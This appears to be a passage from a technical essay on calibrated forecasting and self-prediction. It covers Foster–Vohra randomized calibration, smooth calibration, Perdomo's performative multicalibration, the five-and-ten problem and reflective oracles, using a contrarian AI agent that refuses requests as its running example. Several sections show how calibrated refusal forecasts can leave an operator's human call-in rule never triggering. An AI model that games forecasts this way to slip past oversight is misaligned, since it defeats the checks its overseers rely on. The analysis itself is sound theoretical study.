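4. One random draw picks the forecast and another settles the event, at the same moment.
5. Both players see the results, and the next round begins.

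The opponent can know everything about the forecaster's procedure except the result of the current random draw, and not knowing that result is enough to change who wins. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), point out that the opponent wins if the forecaster may not randomize, and prove that randomizing lets the forecaster win. For any positive tolerance, some randomized procedure brings the calibration error below it after enough rounds, with probability as close to 1 as desired, against every possible opponent. The probability comes from the forecaster's own draws, and the theorem assumes nothing about the events.

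Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the 1991 technical report.

### Hart's minimax proof

Hart found a short proof in 1995. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and in each round the forecaster must choose one of ten values, 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent. The forecaster tries to minimize the calibration error at the end of the game, and the opponent tries to maximize it. The error is measured as the ECE with one group for each forecast value.

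The proof begins with an easier game in which the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including any randomization in it. Before each round the forecaster can then work out the probability of the event, given the history, and announce the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding costs at most 5 points. Chance adds something more, because the number of events in n rounds typically differs from its expected value. The average size of that difference is at most ½√n. The total over the ten forecasts is largest when the forecaster uses each of them 100 times, and it is then 10 × ½ × √100 = 50 events in 1,000 rounds, or another 5 points. The expected error is therefore at most 10 points. With N forecasts and T rounds, the same reasoning gives

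expected calibration error ≤ 1/(2N) + ½√(N/T),

which is at most 1/N once T reaches N³.

In the real game the forecaster doesn't know the opponent's strategy, so Hart applies the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem covers games in which each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If a player has a reply to every opposing strategy that achieves a certain expected score, the player also has a single randomized strategy that achieves at least that score against all of them. This inference works because the game is finite and the players can randomize. Inferences of this kind usually fail. Hart's example is that every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The theorem gives the forecaster a strategy that keeps the expected error to 10 points over 1,000 rounds, whatever the opponent does.

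The proof doesn't identify that strategy, and searching for it directly is infeasible. A strategy without randomization specifies a forecast for every possible history of outcomes. Even a ten-round game has 1,023 such histories, so with ten allowed forecasts there are 10¹⁰²³ strategies to mix.

### A procedure for playing the game

Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a procedure simple enough to run by hand. Suppose the allowed forecasts are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, and each covers the 20-point range around it, so "30" covers frequencies from 20 to 40 percent. A forecast is in order if, when the forecaster has used it, the event has occurred with a frequency inside its range. An unused forecast is also in order.

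If some forecast is in order, the forecaster announces it. If none is, there must be two neighboring forecasts of which the lower has had too many events and the upper too few, because "10" can only go wrong by having too many and "90" by having too few. The forecaster picks between these two at random. Let b be the boundary between their ranges, and let

E = events at the lower forecast − b × uses of it,

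D = b × uses of the upper forecast − events at it.

The forecaster announces the lower forecast with probability D/(D + E) and the upper one with probability E/(D + E), so the one with the smaller error is the more likely choice. (In the rule as printed, the indices are one too high. Foster's proof uses the version given here.)

Suppose the event is that an agent refuses a request. The agent knows the odds but not the draw, and it does its best to be contrary by refusing whenever the average of the forecasts it might face is below 50 percent. In the first five rounds the forecaster tries each forecast once. The agent refuses at 10 and 30 and complies at 50, 70 and 90, so no forecast is in order. The neighbors that err in opposite directions are 30 and 50, and their boundary is 0.4. With one refusal in one use, "30" has E = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With no refusals in one use, "50" has D = 0.4. In round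 6 the forecaster therefore announces 30 with probability 0.4 and 50 with probability 0.6. The average is 42, so the agent refuses. With one possible series of draws, the game continues like this:

| Round | Chance of "30" | Chance of "50" | Drawn | Agent | Refusals at 30 so far | Refusals at 50 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 50 | Refuses | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 50 | Complies | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
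| 8 | 25% | 75% | 30 | Refuses | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 9 | 14% | 86% | 50 | Refuses | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 50 | Complies | 2 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| 11 | 0% | 100% | 50 | Complies | 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 |
| 12 | 25% | 75% | 50 | Refuses | 2 of 2 | 3 of 7 |

The forecast of 30 remains badly calibrated, but the forecaster uses it less and less. When the forecast is 50, the refusal rate settles at about 40 percent, the bottom edge of that forecast's range. The calibration error approaches 10 points, which is half the width of a range and the largest long-run error the procedure allows on this grid.

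The odds work because they make the expected errors cancel. Let y be 1 if the agent refuses and 0 if it complies. Drawing the lower forecast changes E by y − b, and drawing the upper one changes D by b − y. Apart from a remainder of at most 1, the expected change in E² + D² is

2E(y − b) × D/(D + E) + 2D(b − y) × E/(D + E) = 0,

whichever value y takes. The sum of the squared errors over all the forecasts therefore grows by at most 1 per round on average. With m forecasts and T rounds, that limits the expected calibration error to 1/(2m) + √(m/T). Ten forecasts and 4,000 rounds bring it down to 10 points. Hart's argument promises the same after 1,000 rounds, but without a usable strategy.

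The cancellation depends on y being the same for both draws. If the agent could see the draw, it would refuse at 30 and comply at 50. The two terms would then add to 2DE/(D + E), which is positive, and both errors would grow without limit. On a finer grid, the forecaster might be choosing between 49.5 and 50.5 percent, a difference no user would care about. Foster remarks that the randomization only hides the last digit of the forecast, but against a determined opponent the guarantee depends on keeping that digit hidden.

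Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, simplified the procedure further. Their forecaster uses the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 and randomizes between two neighboring values whose past errors have opposite signs, with odds that make the expected past error zero. In the long run, its calibration error is at most 1/(2N), the best possible on that grid. They suggest that all such methods would be better called "backcasting" than forecasting, because the forecaster picks its number so that the next error, in either direction, will on average not worsen its past record, without really predicting the next event.

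*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) proves that some forecaster achieves an average error of order T^(−0.337) over T rounds, and *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) shows that an opponent can keep any forecaster's average error at order T^(−0.456) or higher. Halving the best possible forecaster's error therefore takes between about 4.6 and 7.8 times as many rounds.

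### Passing without knowing anything

The forecaster in the table uses only a tally and has no information about the agent or the requests. In the long run it forecasts 50 percent nearly every time, and the agent refuses about 40 percent of the time. Its Brier score is about 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25, no better than forecasting a fair coin toss at 50 percent. Someone who knew the agent's rule and saw the odds could have predicted every act.

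In *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra conclude that a calibration test can't distinguish a forecaster who knows no meteorology from one who knows the true probabilities. They also consider stricter audits. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet, a constant forecast of 50 percent is calibrated overall and on odd and even days separately. It fails if the auditor checks only days that follow two dry ones, since it always rains then. The auditor can add that check and many others, but Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can pass any countable collection of them at once, such as the set of all checks a computer could carry out.

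Sandroni showed that the problem extends beyond calibration tests. If a test ends after a fixed number of rounds, and a forecaster announcing the true probabilities would pass it with, say, 95 percent probability, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can also pass it with 95 percent probability, whatever the outcomes. The proof resembles Hart's. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could pass by announcing the true probabilities, so by a version of the minimax theorem, there is one randomized strategy that passes against every opponent. According to Foster and Vohra, keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat an unknown test as a random mixture of known ones.

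These results are about judging one forecaster's record on its own. Comparing two forecasters' Brier scores on the same events can still show which one knows more.

Calibration without knowledge has some practical value. Foster and Hart imagine a traveler who lands in an unfamiliar city and has to decide from the forecast whether to unpack an umbrella. If every city's forecasts are calibrated, a rule such as "unpack it above 70 percent" works everywhere, and the traveler doesn't need to study the local forecaster's habits. An operator could use calibrated forecasts in the same way, calling in a human whenever the forecast probability that an agent will refuse is above 70 percent. But if the forecasts never go above 70 percent, as in the table, the operator never calls anyone in.

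### When the opponent is the agent itself

In self-prediction, one language model can be both the forecaster and the opponent whose actions are forecast. The opponent needn't be hostile. The theorem holds however the model behaves, whether it tries to match its forecasts, ignores them, or changes its habits halfway through.

The guarantee also holds when past forecasts influence behavior. The opponent may remember every past forecast and react to it, so a developer could show the model a complete log of its earlier forecasts, or train it on that log, and keep the guarantee as long as the current forecast stays hidden until the model has acted.

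A separate conversation isn't always enough for that, because the acting copy could work out a deterministic forecast itself. The draw has to come from a source of randomness that the acting copy can't reproduce.

Foster's procedure also requires a tally of every earlier forecast and its outcome. A model asked in thousands of unconnected conversations whether it will refuse has no such tally. A short program outside the model could keep one and issue the forecasts without needing to consult the model, so the program's calibration would be no evidence that the model can predict its own behavior. Its calibration would also be guaranteed only across all requests combined, so errors on different kinds of request could cancel out.

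An operator who shows each forecast to the model or its users before the model acts can't have this guarantee, but can still achieve smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts.

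## Calibration when the forecast is known before the act

Randomizing protects a forecaster only while the agent can't see which forecast was drawn. If an operator shows the agent each forecast before it acts, the contrarian refuses whenever the forecast probability of refusal is below 50 percent and complies otherwise. Each forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points, however the forecaster randomizes.

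Foster and Hart compare this with a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose each move at random with probability one third, but this is useless against an opponent who sees the chosen move before responding. If a player has an optimal strategy that doesn't involve randomizing, it stays optimal even when the opponent knows it. A forecaster whose forecasts will be visible therefore needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on keeping a random choice hidden.

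### Pooling nearby forecasts

When the forecast is known before the act, no forecasting method can guarantee ordinary calibration, but some can guarantee a weaker form called smooth calibration. In their 2018 paper on leaky forecasts, Foster and Hart imagine 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 percent, of which 10 were rainy, and 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 percent, of which 80 were rainy. If each forecast value is scored separately, the average error is about 33 percentage points. Smooth calibration groups nearby forecasts together, and by that measure the record is good, because the forecast was close to 30 percent on all 300 days and it rained on 90 of them, or exactly 30 percent.

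The pooling uses a weight Λ(q, p) between 0 and 1, which sets how much a forecast of q counts when the test looks at p. One common choice is the "tent" function

Λ(q, p) = max(0, 1 − |q − p|/δ).

With δ = 0.1, a forecast of exactly p counts fully, one 5 points away counts half, and one 10 or more points away doesn't count. For each round t, the test computes the weighted average of the outcomes and of the forecasts near pₜ:

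ȳₜ = Σₛ Λ(pₛ, pₜ) yₛ / Σₛ Λ(pₛ, pₜ),

p̄ₜ = Σₛ Λ(pₛ, pₜ) pₛ / Σₛ Λ(pₛ, pₜ).

The smooth calibration error over T rounds is the average gap between them:

(1/T) Σₜ |ȳₜ − p̄ₜ|.

If Λ is 1 for identical forecasts and 0 for all others, this becomes the ECE with one group for each forecast value.

The 2018 theorem covers weight functions Λ whose steepness in q is at most L. A tent of half-width δ has steepness 1/δ. For any tolerance ε above 0 and any L, some deterministic procedure keeps the smooth calibration error at or below ε from some round onward, for every such weight function and whatever the agent does. The procedure uses only a fixed number of recent rounds and chooses its forecasts from a finite grid.

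The guarantee already covers an agent that runs the deterministic procedure itself, so it still holds when the agent is shown the forecast. Some randomized procedures also remain smoothly calibrated when the agent sees the draw. Foster and Hart note that this is true of Foster's tally procedure, which draws between two neighboring values, as long as those values are very close. A contrarian agent still makes both forecasts badly wrong, but the errors are in opposite directions and cancel when pooled.

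### How a fixed point replaces the hidden draw

K29, a procedure that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues devised in 2005, shows the mechanism in a few lines. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* describes a general version. In the simplest case the forecaster looks only at its own record. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ be the error in round i. Before each round, the forecaster computes the pooled past error around every possible forecast p,

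S(p) = Σᵢ k(pᵢ, p) eᵢ,

where k is a continuous weight such as the tent function. If S(1) is zero or positive, it forecasts 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, it forecasts 0. If neither holds, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it crosses zero somewhere in between, and the forecaster finds the crossing by repeated halving. In all three cases the forecast is a fixed point of the map that sends p to p + S(p), cut off at 0 and 1.

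To see why this works, let V be the sum of k(pᵢ, pⱼ)eᵢeⱼ over all pairs of rounds, a measure of the total pooled error. A new forecast p with error e changes V by

2e × S(p) + e².

When S(p) = 0, the first term vanishes whether or not the agent acts, whereas the matching terms in Foster's tally procedure cancel only on average over the draw. At forecasts of 0 and 1, the first term can't be positive, because a forecast of 1 can only be too high and a forecast of 0 can only be too low. V therefore grows by at most 1 per round, and the average pooled error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

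When k(q, p) = 1 − |q − p| and the agent is the contrarian, the first eight forecasts are 100, 0, 50, 30, 53, 38, 53 and 41 percent. The agent refuses after the forecasts of 0, 30, 38 and 41 percent and complies after the others. The forecasts approach 50 percent from both sides, and the refusals after the low forecasts offset the compliance after the high ones.

Foster and Hart allow more than two options, and their proof needs Brouwer's theorem. In the two-option case, their forecaster repeatedly fits a linear formula that predicts the act from the forecast p and from a weight w(p) between 0 and 1. This is circular, since the formula needs the forecast as an input before it can produce one. But its output changes continuously with p, so some p makes the output equal to the input, and the forecaster announces that p. The fitting method guarantees that no fixed formula would have done much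 better in hindsight. One such formula adds a little to the forecast wherever w is large:

(1/T) Σ (y − p)² ≤ (1/T) Σ (y − p − √ε w(p))² + ε.

Expanding the square gives

(1/T) Σ w(p)(y − p) ≤ √ε.

The forecasts that w picks out can't have been much too low on average, because otherwise adding to them would have helped. The same argument with subtraction shows that they can't have been much too high on average either.

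If the agent's response is also smooth, these smoothly calibrated procedures must forecast close to a fixed point of the response function g in most rounds, even without being given g. For example, suppose g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, whose fixed point is 1/3. If a procedure kept forecasting around 60 percent, the refusal rate would be 42 percent after a forecast of 55 percent and 46 percent after a forecast of 65 percent. All the forecasts in that range are 13 to 19 points too high, so their errors don't cancel when pooled. The procedures also reach a fixed point when the response is so steep that repeatedly correcting the forecast would make it swing ever wider.

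The pooling has to be narrow compared with the range over which g changes. The softened contrarian's refusal rate falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the forecast rises from 45 to 56 percent. It refuses 82 percent of the time after a forecast of 49 percent and 18 percent of the time after a forecast of 52 percent, but a tent with δ = 0.1 pools the two forecasts, so their errors largely cancel.

Foster and Hart apply the theorem to games. Suppose several players read the same public forecast of what all of them will do, and each chooses a nearly best reply that varies smoothly with the forecast. Smooth calibration makes the forecast close to the actual play in most rounds, so in those rounds each player is nearly best-replying to what the others actually do. This is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only its own strategy. Players who know the deterministic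 procedure can each compute the same forecast privately.

### What a user learns from 49 and 51

Smooth calibration is an easy standard for forecasters to meet. Hart (2018), in *Calibrated Forecasts and Game Dynamics*, lists its benefit for forecasting as "nothing good", since it only makes the test easier to pass.

A forecaster can easily achieve a low smooth calibration error against the contrarian agent by ignoring all information and alternating between forecasts of 49 and 51 percent. The agent refuses after every 49 and never after a 51, so the ordinary calibration error is 51 points. Under a tent with δ = 0.1, the test at each forecast also includes the other forecast at 80 percent weight. Around 49, the pooled refusal rate is 1/1.8, or 56 percent, against an average forecast of 49.9 percent. Around 51, it is 44 percent against 50.1 percent. The smooth error is therefore 5.7 points,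 and alternating between 49.99 and 50.01 percent reduces it to 0.05. A tent with δ = 0.02 wouldn't pool 49 with 51, so the error would be 51 points again. This is why the theorem fixes L before the forecaster chooses its procedure.

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result that a closely related version of the smooth error equals, to within a factor of two, the smallest average distance the forecasts would have to move to be perfectly calibrated. Here that distance is one point, because replacing every forecast with 50 would match the refusal rate of exactly 50 percent. But this replacement is made after the fact, and if the forecaster had announced 50 each time, the contrarian would never have refused.

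Someone who acts on the forecasts can do very badly. Suppose an operator asks a colleague to stand by whenever the forecast chance of refusal is above 50 percent. The colleague then waits through the requests that the model answers and is away for every refusal. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives the same example with umbrellas, where the forecast chance of rain is 50.01 percent on dry days and 49.99 percent on wet ones. Gopalan and colleagues show that, however small the smooth error is, there are forecasts and a decision for which a user who takes the numbers at face value has an expected loss of 1, while a user who first relabels them has a loss of 0.

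In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart argue that the weaker test harms decision makers little. Near the threshold, it hardly matters which action the user takes, so a sensible user can switch gradually from one to the other by randomizing. This argument depends on the user actually randomizing. For the operator with a 50 percent cutoff, the choice matters a lot on any given occasion, because the true rate after a forecast of "49" is 100 percent.

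Hartline and colleagues' remedy is to make switching gradual by adding random noise to each forecast before anyone acts on it. If the forecasts are a distance ε from calibration, the noisy forecasts have an ECE of order √ε, and they prove that no method of correcting forecasts one at a time can guarantee a better order. In the operator's case, adding a random amount between −5 and +5 points makes the decision right 40 percent of the time instead of never. The noise has to stay private, because a contrarian that saw the noisy forecast would contradict it instead of the original.

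An observer who kept a record of forecasts and outcomes could do far better. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the past frequency of the event after that same forecast removes essentially all of the calibration error from the Brier score, whatever the sequence of events. The observer here would say 50 the first time each number appears, and from then on 100 after "49" and 0 after "51". Over 1,000 rounds, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.26 and the observer's is 0.0005. The forecaster's two numbers perfectly separated the rounds where the event happened from those where it didn't, but they were nearly useless as probabilities. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that such a guarantee for the Brier score need not carry over to other scores that reward honest probabilities. Like the noise, the observer's corrections work only if the agent never sees them.

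### From a running procedure to one predictor

The procedures so far need the outcome of every round, and their simplest forms ignore the content of the request. An operator may prefer a finished predictor that reads a request and gives a forecast without further feedback. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Juan Carlos Perdomo proves that an operator can find such a predictor efficiently even when the forecasts influence the outcomes.

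Requests with features x arrive from a fixed distribution. The predictor f gives a forecast p, possibly at random, and the agent then acts with a probability that may depend on x and p in any way at all, including sudden jumps. Let C be a collection of tests, each a function c(x, p). The predictor is ε-performatively multicalibrated with respect to C if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C,

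where the outcomes y are the ones that the forecasts themselves bring about. Each test weights the occasions differently. If the only test is the constant 1, the average forecast has to match the overall rate of the act, which is how Perdomo reads the standard of Simon and of Grunberg and Modigliani. A test that equals 1 for medical requests and 0 for the rest requires a match on medical requests, and a test that grows with p checks whether high forecasts err differently from low ones.

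The predictor is derived from an online game in which the forecaster moves first. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule that turns features into a forecast, and an opponent who sees the rule picks the request and the outcome. An algorithm such as K29, with a weight k that also compares the features of requests, keeps the total error |Σ c(xₜ, pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ)| below some bound Regret(n) after n rounds for every test c in C.

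To convert this into a single predictor, the operator runs the algorithm on the real agent for n requests, showing each forecast before the agent acts, and saves all n rules. For a new request, the finished predictor picks one of the saved rules at random and announces its forecast. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance of failure, its error on every test is at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/n).

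The bound holds because the agent was reacting to each rule's forecasts while the operator collected the data. The average error in the log therefore estimates the error of a rule chosen at random, and the second term allows for chance variation in the sample.

For a finite set of tests that are continuous in the forecast, K29 has regret of at most √(n|C|). With 20 tests and 95 percent confidence, this limits the error averaged over all requests to about 14 percentage points after 10,000 requests and 1.4 after a million. If a test covers only a tenth of the requests, the error within that tenth could be ten times as large. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's response to a given request and forecast doesn't change over time, so a developer who fine-tunes the model would have to collect the data again.

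### Which tests each result covers

Oakes proved that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every sequence of events. Perdomo claims in the abstract that accurate prediction is possible "regardless of how predictions influence data". The two results are compatible because they concern different tests of forecasts.

Perdomo's definition allows any test, but the guarantee for K29 requires tests that are continuous in the forecast. A version of Belot's high-low check shows why. This test equals +1 for forecasts below 50 percent and −1 for all others. Against the contrarian, c(p)(y − p) is at least 0.5 in every round, so every predictor fails, whether it randomizes or not. The conversion theorem still holds for this test, but it doesn't help because no online algorithm can keep the regret small.

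| Result | What the test examines | What the agent knows when it acts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakes | Each exact forecast | The forecast | No deterministic forecaster always passes |
| Foster and Vohra | Each exact forecast | The odds, not the draw | A randomizing forecaster can pass |
| Foster and Hart | Nearby forecasts, pooled | The forecast | A deterministic forecaster can pass |
| Perdomo | Features, and the forecast through continuous tests | The forecast | A random choice among saved rules can pass |

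Perdomo's predictor also randomizes, but it doesn't need to hide its forecast. The agent can see which forecast was chosen and react to it, as it did during data collection. Against a contrarian, the saved rules include forecasts just below and just above 50 percent, and choosing between them at random makes their opposite errors cancel.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo warns that a predictor can pass all these tests and still be as inaccurate as possible. The simplest example is the agent with g(p) = p, for which every forecast is calibrated. If the forecast is always 50 percent, the agent acts with probability one half, and the average squared error is 0.25. This equals the variance of its acts, so the forecast explains none of that variance. If the forecast is always 100 percent, the agent always acts and the error is 0.

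Two definitions from the theory of performative prediction separate these cases. A predictor is performatively stable if no rival in a given set would have a lower expected error on the outcomes that the predictor itself brings about. It is performatively optimal if no rival in the set would have a lower expected error when each is judged on the outcomes that it would bring about itself. Always forecasting 50 percent is stable here, since a rival that forecasts 70 percent, for example, would have a higher expected error (0.29) on the same coin flips. Always forecasting 50 percent isn't optimal, because a rival that forecasts 100 percent would produce different acts and predict them perfectly.

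Perdomo proves that multicalibration leads to stability. If a predictor with forecasts p passes the right tests, then the acts can be treated as tosses of coins that land heads with probability p when comparing the predictor with its rivals. For such tosses, p has the lowest expected squared error, so no rival can do better on those acts. Unlike earlier proofs that retraining reaches a stable model, this one doesn't require the data to respond smoothly to the forecasts. But it doesn't cover the acts that other forecasts would have caused.

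Perdomo's own example is harsher than g(p) = p. The agent acts with probability p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 50 percent and p − 0.01 for higher forecasts, so no forecast is exactly right. A predictor that tosses a coin between 50 percent and a very slightly higher number can pass every continuous test to any desired precision, yet its squared error is about 0.25, roughly the worst possible. Always forecasting 0 gives a squared error of 0.01, the best possible, but fails a test of average calibration that the coin-tossing predictor passes, because the forecast is one percentage point too low.

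Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. But for a model that refuses with whatever probability it reads, squared error doesn't favor either outcome, since forecasts of 0 and 100 percent are both perfectly accurate. A procedure that seeks only calibration chooses between them arbitrarily. K29 checks S(1) before S(0), so with an empty record it forecasts 100 percent. The model refuses, the error is zero, and K29 keeps forecasting 100 percent. If the two checks were swapped, K29 would keep forecasting 0 percent and the same model would answer every request.

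## Agents that reason about their own reasoning

K29 and similar procedures forecast an agent from the outside. An agent that can inspect its own program may also forecast itself and use the forecast to decide what to do. If a program tries to compute whether it will refuse a request and then does the opposite of the answer, any answer it computes will be wrong. If it tries to compute the answer by running a copy of itself, that copy runs another copy, and so on, so none of them finishes.

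Self-knowledge can also mislead an agent that isn't built to defy anything.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money matters. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the agent and its world as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world program pays out whatever the agent takes, so the payoff U is 5 if the agent's choice A is 5, and 10 if A is 10. The agent spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of statements of the form

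if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y,

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though such a proof seems impossible. Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five, since 5 is more than 0.
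2. The world then pays $5, so "if A = 5 then U = 5" is true.
3. "If A = 10 then U = 0" is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent didn't take the ten.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
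6. So P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

In the forum thread *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, one reader objects that the agent may never find a proof of P even if one exists. An agent that stops searching early does miss the proof and takes the ten. But logicians have proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so the problem returns if the limit is large enough. A reply adds that the difficulty extends beyond this program, because any agent needs some way to reason about the option it will turn down.

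The agent can correctly predict every time that it will take the five and receive $5. Even "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true as a material conditional, because the agent never takes the ten. For the same reason, comparing its forecasts with outcomes can't reveal its mistake about what taking the ten would yield.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that their program is slightly rigged, since it takes the ten by default and the five only after finding a proof. A fairer agent would search for any proof about both payoffs, shortest first, and take whichever bill the proof shows is better. In this simple world it finds the ordinary proof and takes the ten. When the world program is harder to analyze, ordinary proofs get longer but self-confirming ones hardly do, so the agent may find a self-confirming one first. The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which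 credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts proofs from others after checking that they are valid. (UDT is updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have committed to in advance.) A malicious adviser can exploit this agent by giving it a valid proof that the worse action is best, because the agent will act on the proof and so make its conclusion true.

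The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. An agent certain it will take the five assigns probability 0 to taking the ten, so calculating its expected payoff given that it takes the ten requires dividing 0 by 0. A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. Suppose the agent takes the ten only when a cosmic ray has scrambled its circuits, and a scrambled agent loses the money nine times in ten. Its expected payoff given that it takes the ten is then $1, which is accurate but a bad reason to take the five.

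A better remedy is to make the agent try each action now and then. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. The agent then learns from experience what the neglected action leads to, provided it can't tell when it is about to experiment. But an unpredictable act can have different consequences from a habitual one. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft but would never hire a habitual thief, so the agent's experiments would make stealing look better than it is as a policy.

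### Oracles that can answer questions about their own users

Two programs that try to predict each other can fall into the same endless loop as one that simulates itself. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs with each other's code, they can't both predict correctly, because the loser would have switched if it had predicted the other's choice.

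*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the loop with an oracle, which in computer science is a hypothetical black box that a program can consult. Each question consists of a program M and a threshold p. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle, but it must finish with probability 1 and return 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it answers every such question as follows.

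| Probability that M returns 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above p | 1 |
| Below p | 0 |
| Exactly p | 0 or 1, at random with any odds |

Now let M be a contrarian. It asks the oracle whether its own chance of returning 1 is above a threshold of 0.5, and returns the opposite of the answer. Let q be the chance that the oracle answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer 1 and M would never return 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − q were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer 0 and M would always return 1, which is also a contradiction. So 1 − q must be 0.5, where the oracle may answer at random, and it answers 1 half the time. With a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle answers 1 in 70 percent of cases and M returns 1 in the other 30 percent.

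M always returns the opposite of the answer it receives, but no answer is wrong, because the answers describe M's probability of returning 1, not its next output. When that probability is exactly 0.5, the rules allow either answer. Random answers at this threshold fill the jump in the contrarian's response function with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 0.5.

Fallenstein and colleagues use the same idea to prove that a reflective oracle exists for all programs at once. They start with two lists of guesses, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question and the probability that each program returns 1, and then update both. A program's new value depends on its next step. If that step is a coin toss, the new value is the average of the values of the two programs it could lead to. If it is a call to the oracle, the average is weighted by the guessed probabilities of the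 oracle's answers. The oracle's new value for a question is 1 if the program's guessed probability is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to maps that allow a range of results. A version of it for infinitely many dimensions guarantees that the update can leave some pair of lists unchanged, and that pair describes a reflective oracle.

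Agents can use such an oracle to make decisions. For a choice between heads and tails, with payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability

½ (1 + expected payoff from heads − expected payoff from tails).

The agent queries the oracle about this program with a threshold of ½ and plays heads if the answer is 1. In Matching Pennies, one player wants the choices to match and the opponent wants them to differ. Let s be the probability that the opponent plays heads. The matching player's formula then gives ½(1 + s − (1 − s)) = s. If s is above ½, the matching player always plays heads, so the opponent always plays tails and s is 0. If s is below ½, the matching player always plays tails, so the opponent always plays heads and s is 1. Only s = ½ is consistent, and by the same reasoning the matching player also plays heads half the time. This is the game's mixed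 Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomize. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

This freedom gives the oracle the same discretion as a forecaster facing a compliant agent. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 exceeds 0.5, then returns the oracle's answer. The oracle can consistently always answer 1, always answer 0, or answer at random with even odds. If several agents consult different oracles, their predictions may be inconsistent with one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the assumption of a shared oracle as critical but hard to justify.

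An agent with a reflective oracle would take the ten-dollar bill. If $10 counts as a payoff of 1 and $5 as 0.5, the formula gives ½(1 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.75 for taking the ten, and the oracle returns 1. The agent chooses correctly because its designers gave it a model of what each action would cause, including the action it won't take, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem had to work out those consequences from its own code.

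No ordinary program can replace the oracle, even if it tosses coins. If one could, a new contrarian could work through the program's possible coin tosses and estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the chance q that it answers 1 when given this contrarian and a threshold of 0.5. The contrarian returns 0 if its estimate is above 50 percent and 1 otherwise. It tosses no coins itself, so its probability of returning 1 is either 0 or 1, and q should equal that probability. But the contrarian returns 0 only when q is at least 40 percent, and 1 only when q is at most 60 percent, so the program is wrong either way. A reflective oracle's odds therefore have to be beyond what the programs consulting it can compute, whereas the forecaster in the calibration game can win even though the opponent knows the odds of each forecast.

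Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, according to the 2025 paper, which means a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities, though it can't determine how close they are. For a finite set of n questions, in which the programs ask only about one another and consult the oracle at most B times each, Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give the answers. The game for the lone contrarian has three players. The existence of reflective oracles proves that agents can have accurate beliefs about themselves and one another without contradiction, but it doesn't provide a practical way for an agent with limited computing power to arrive at those beliefs.

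### Logical induction

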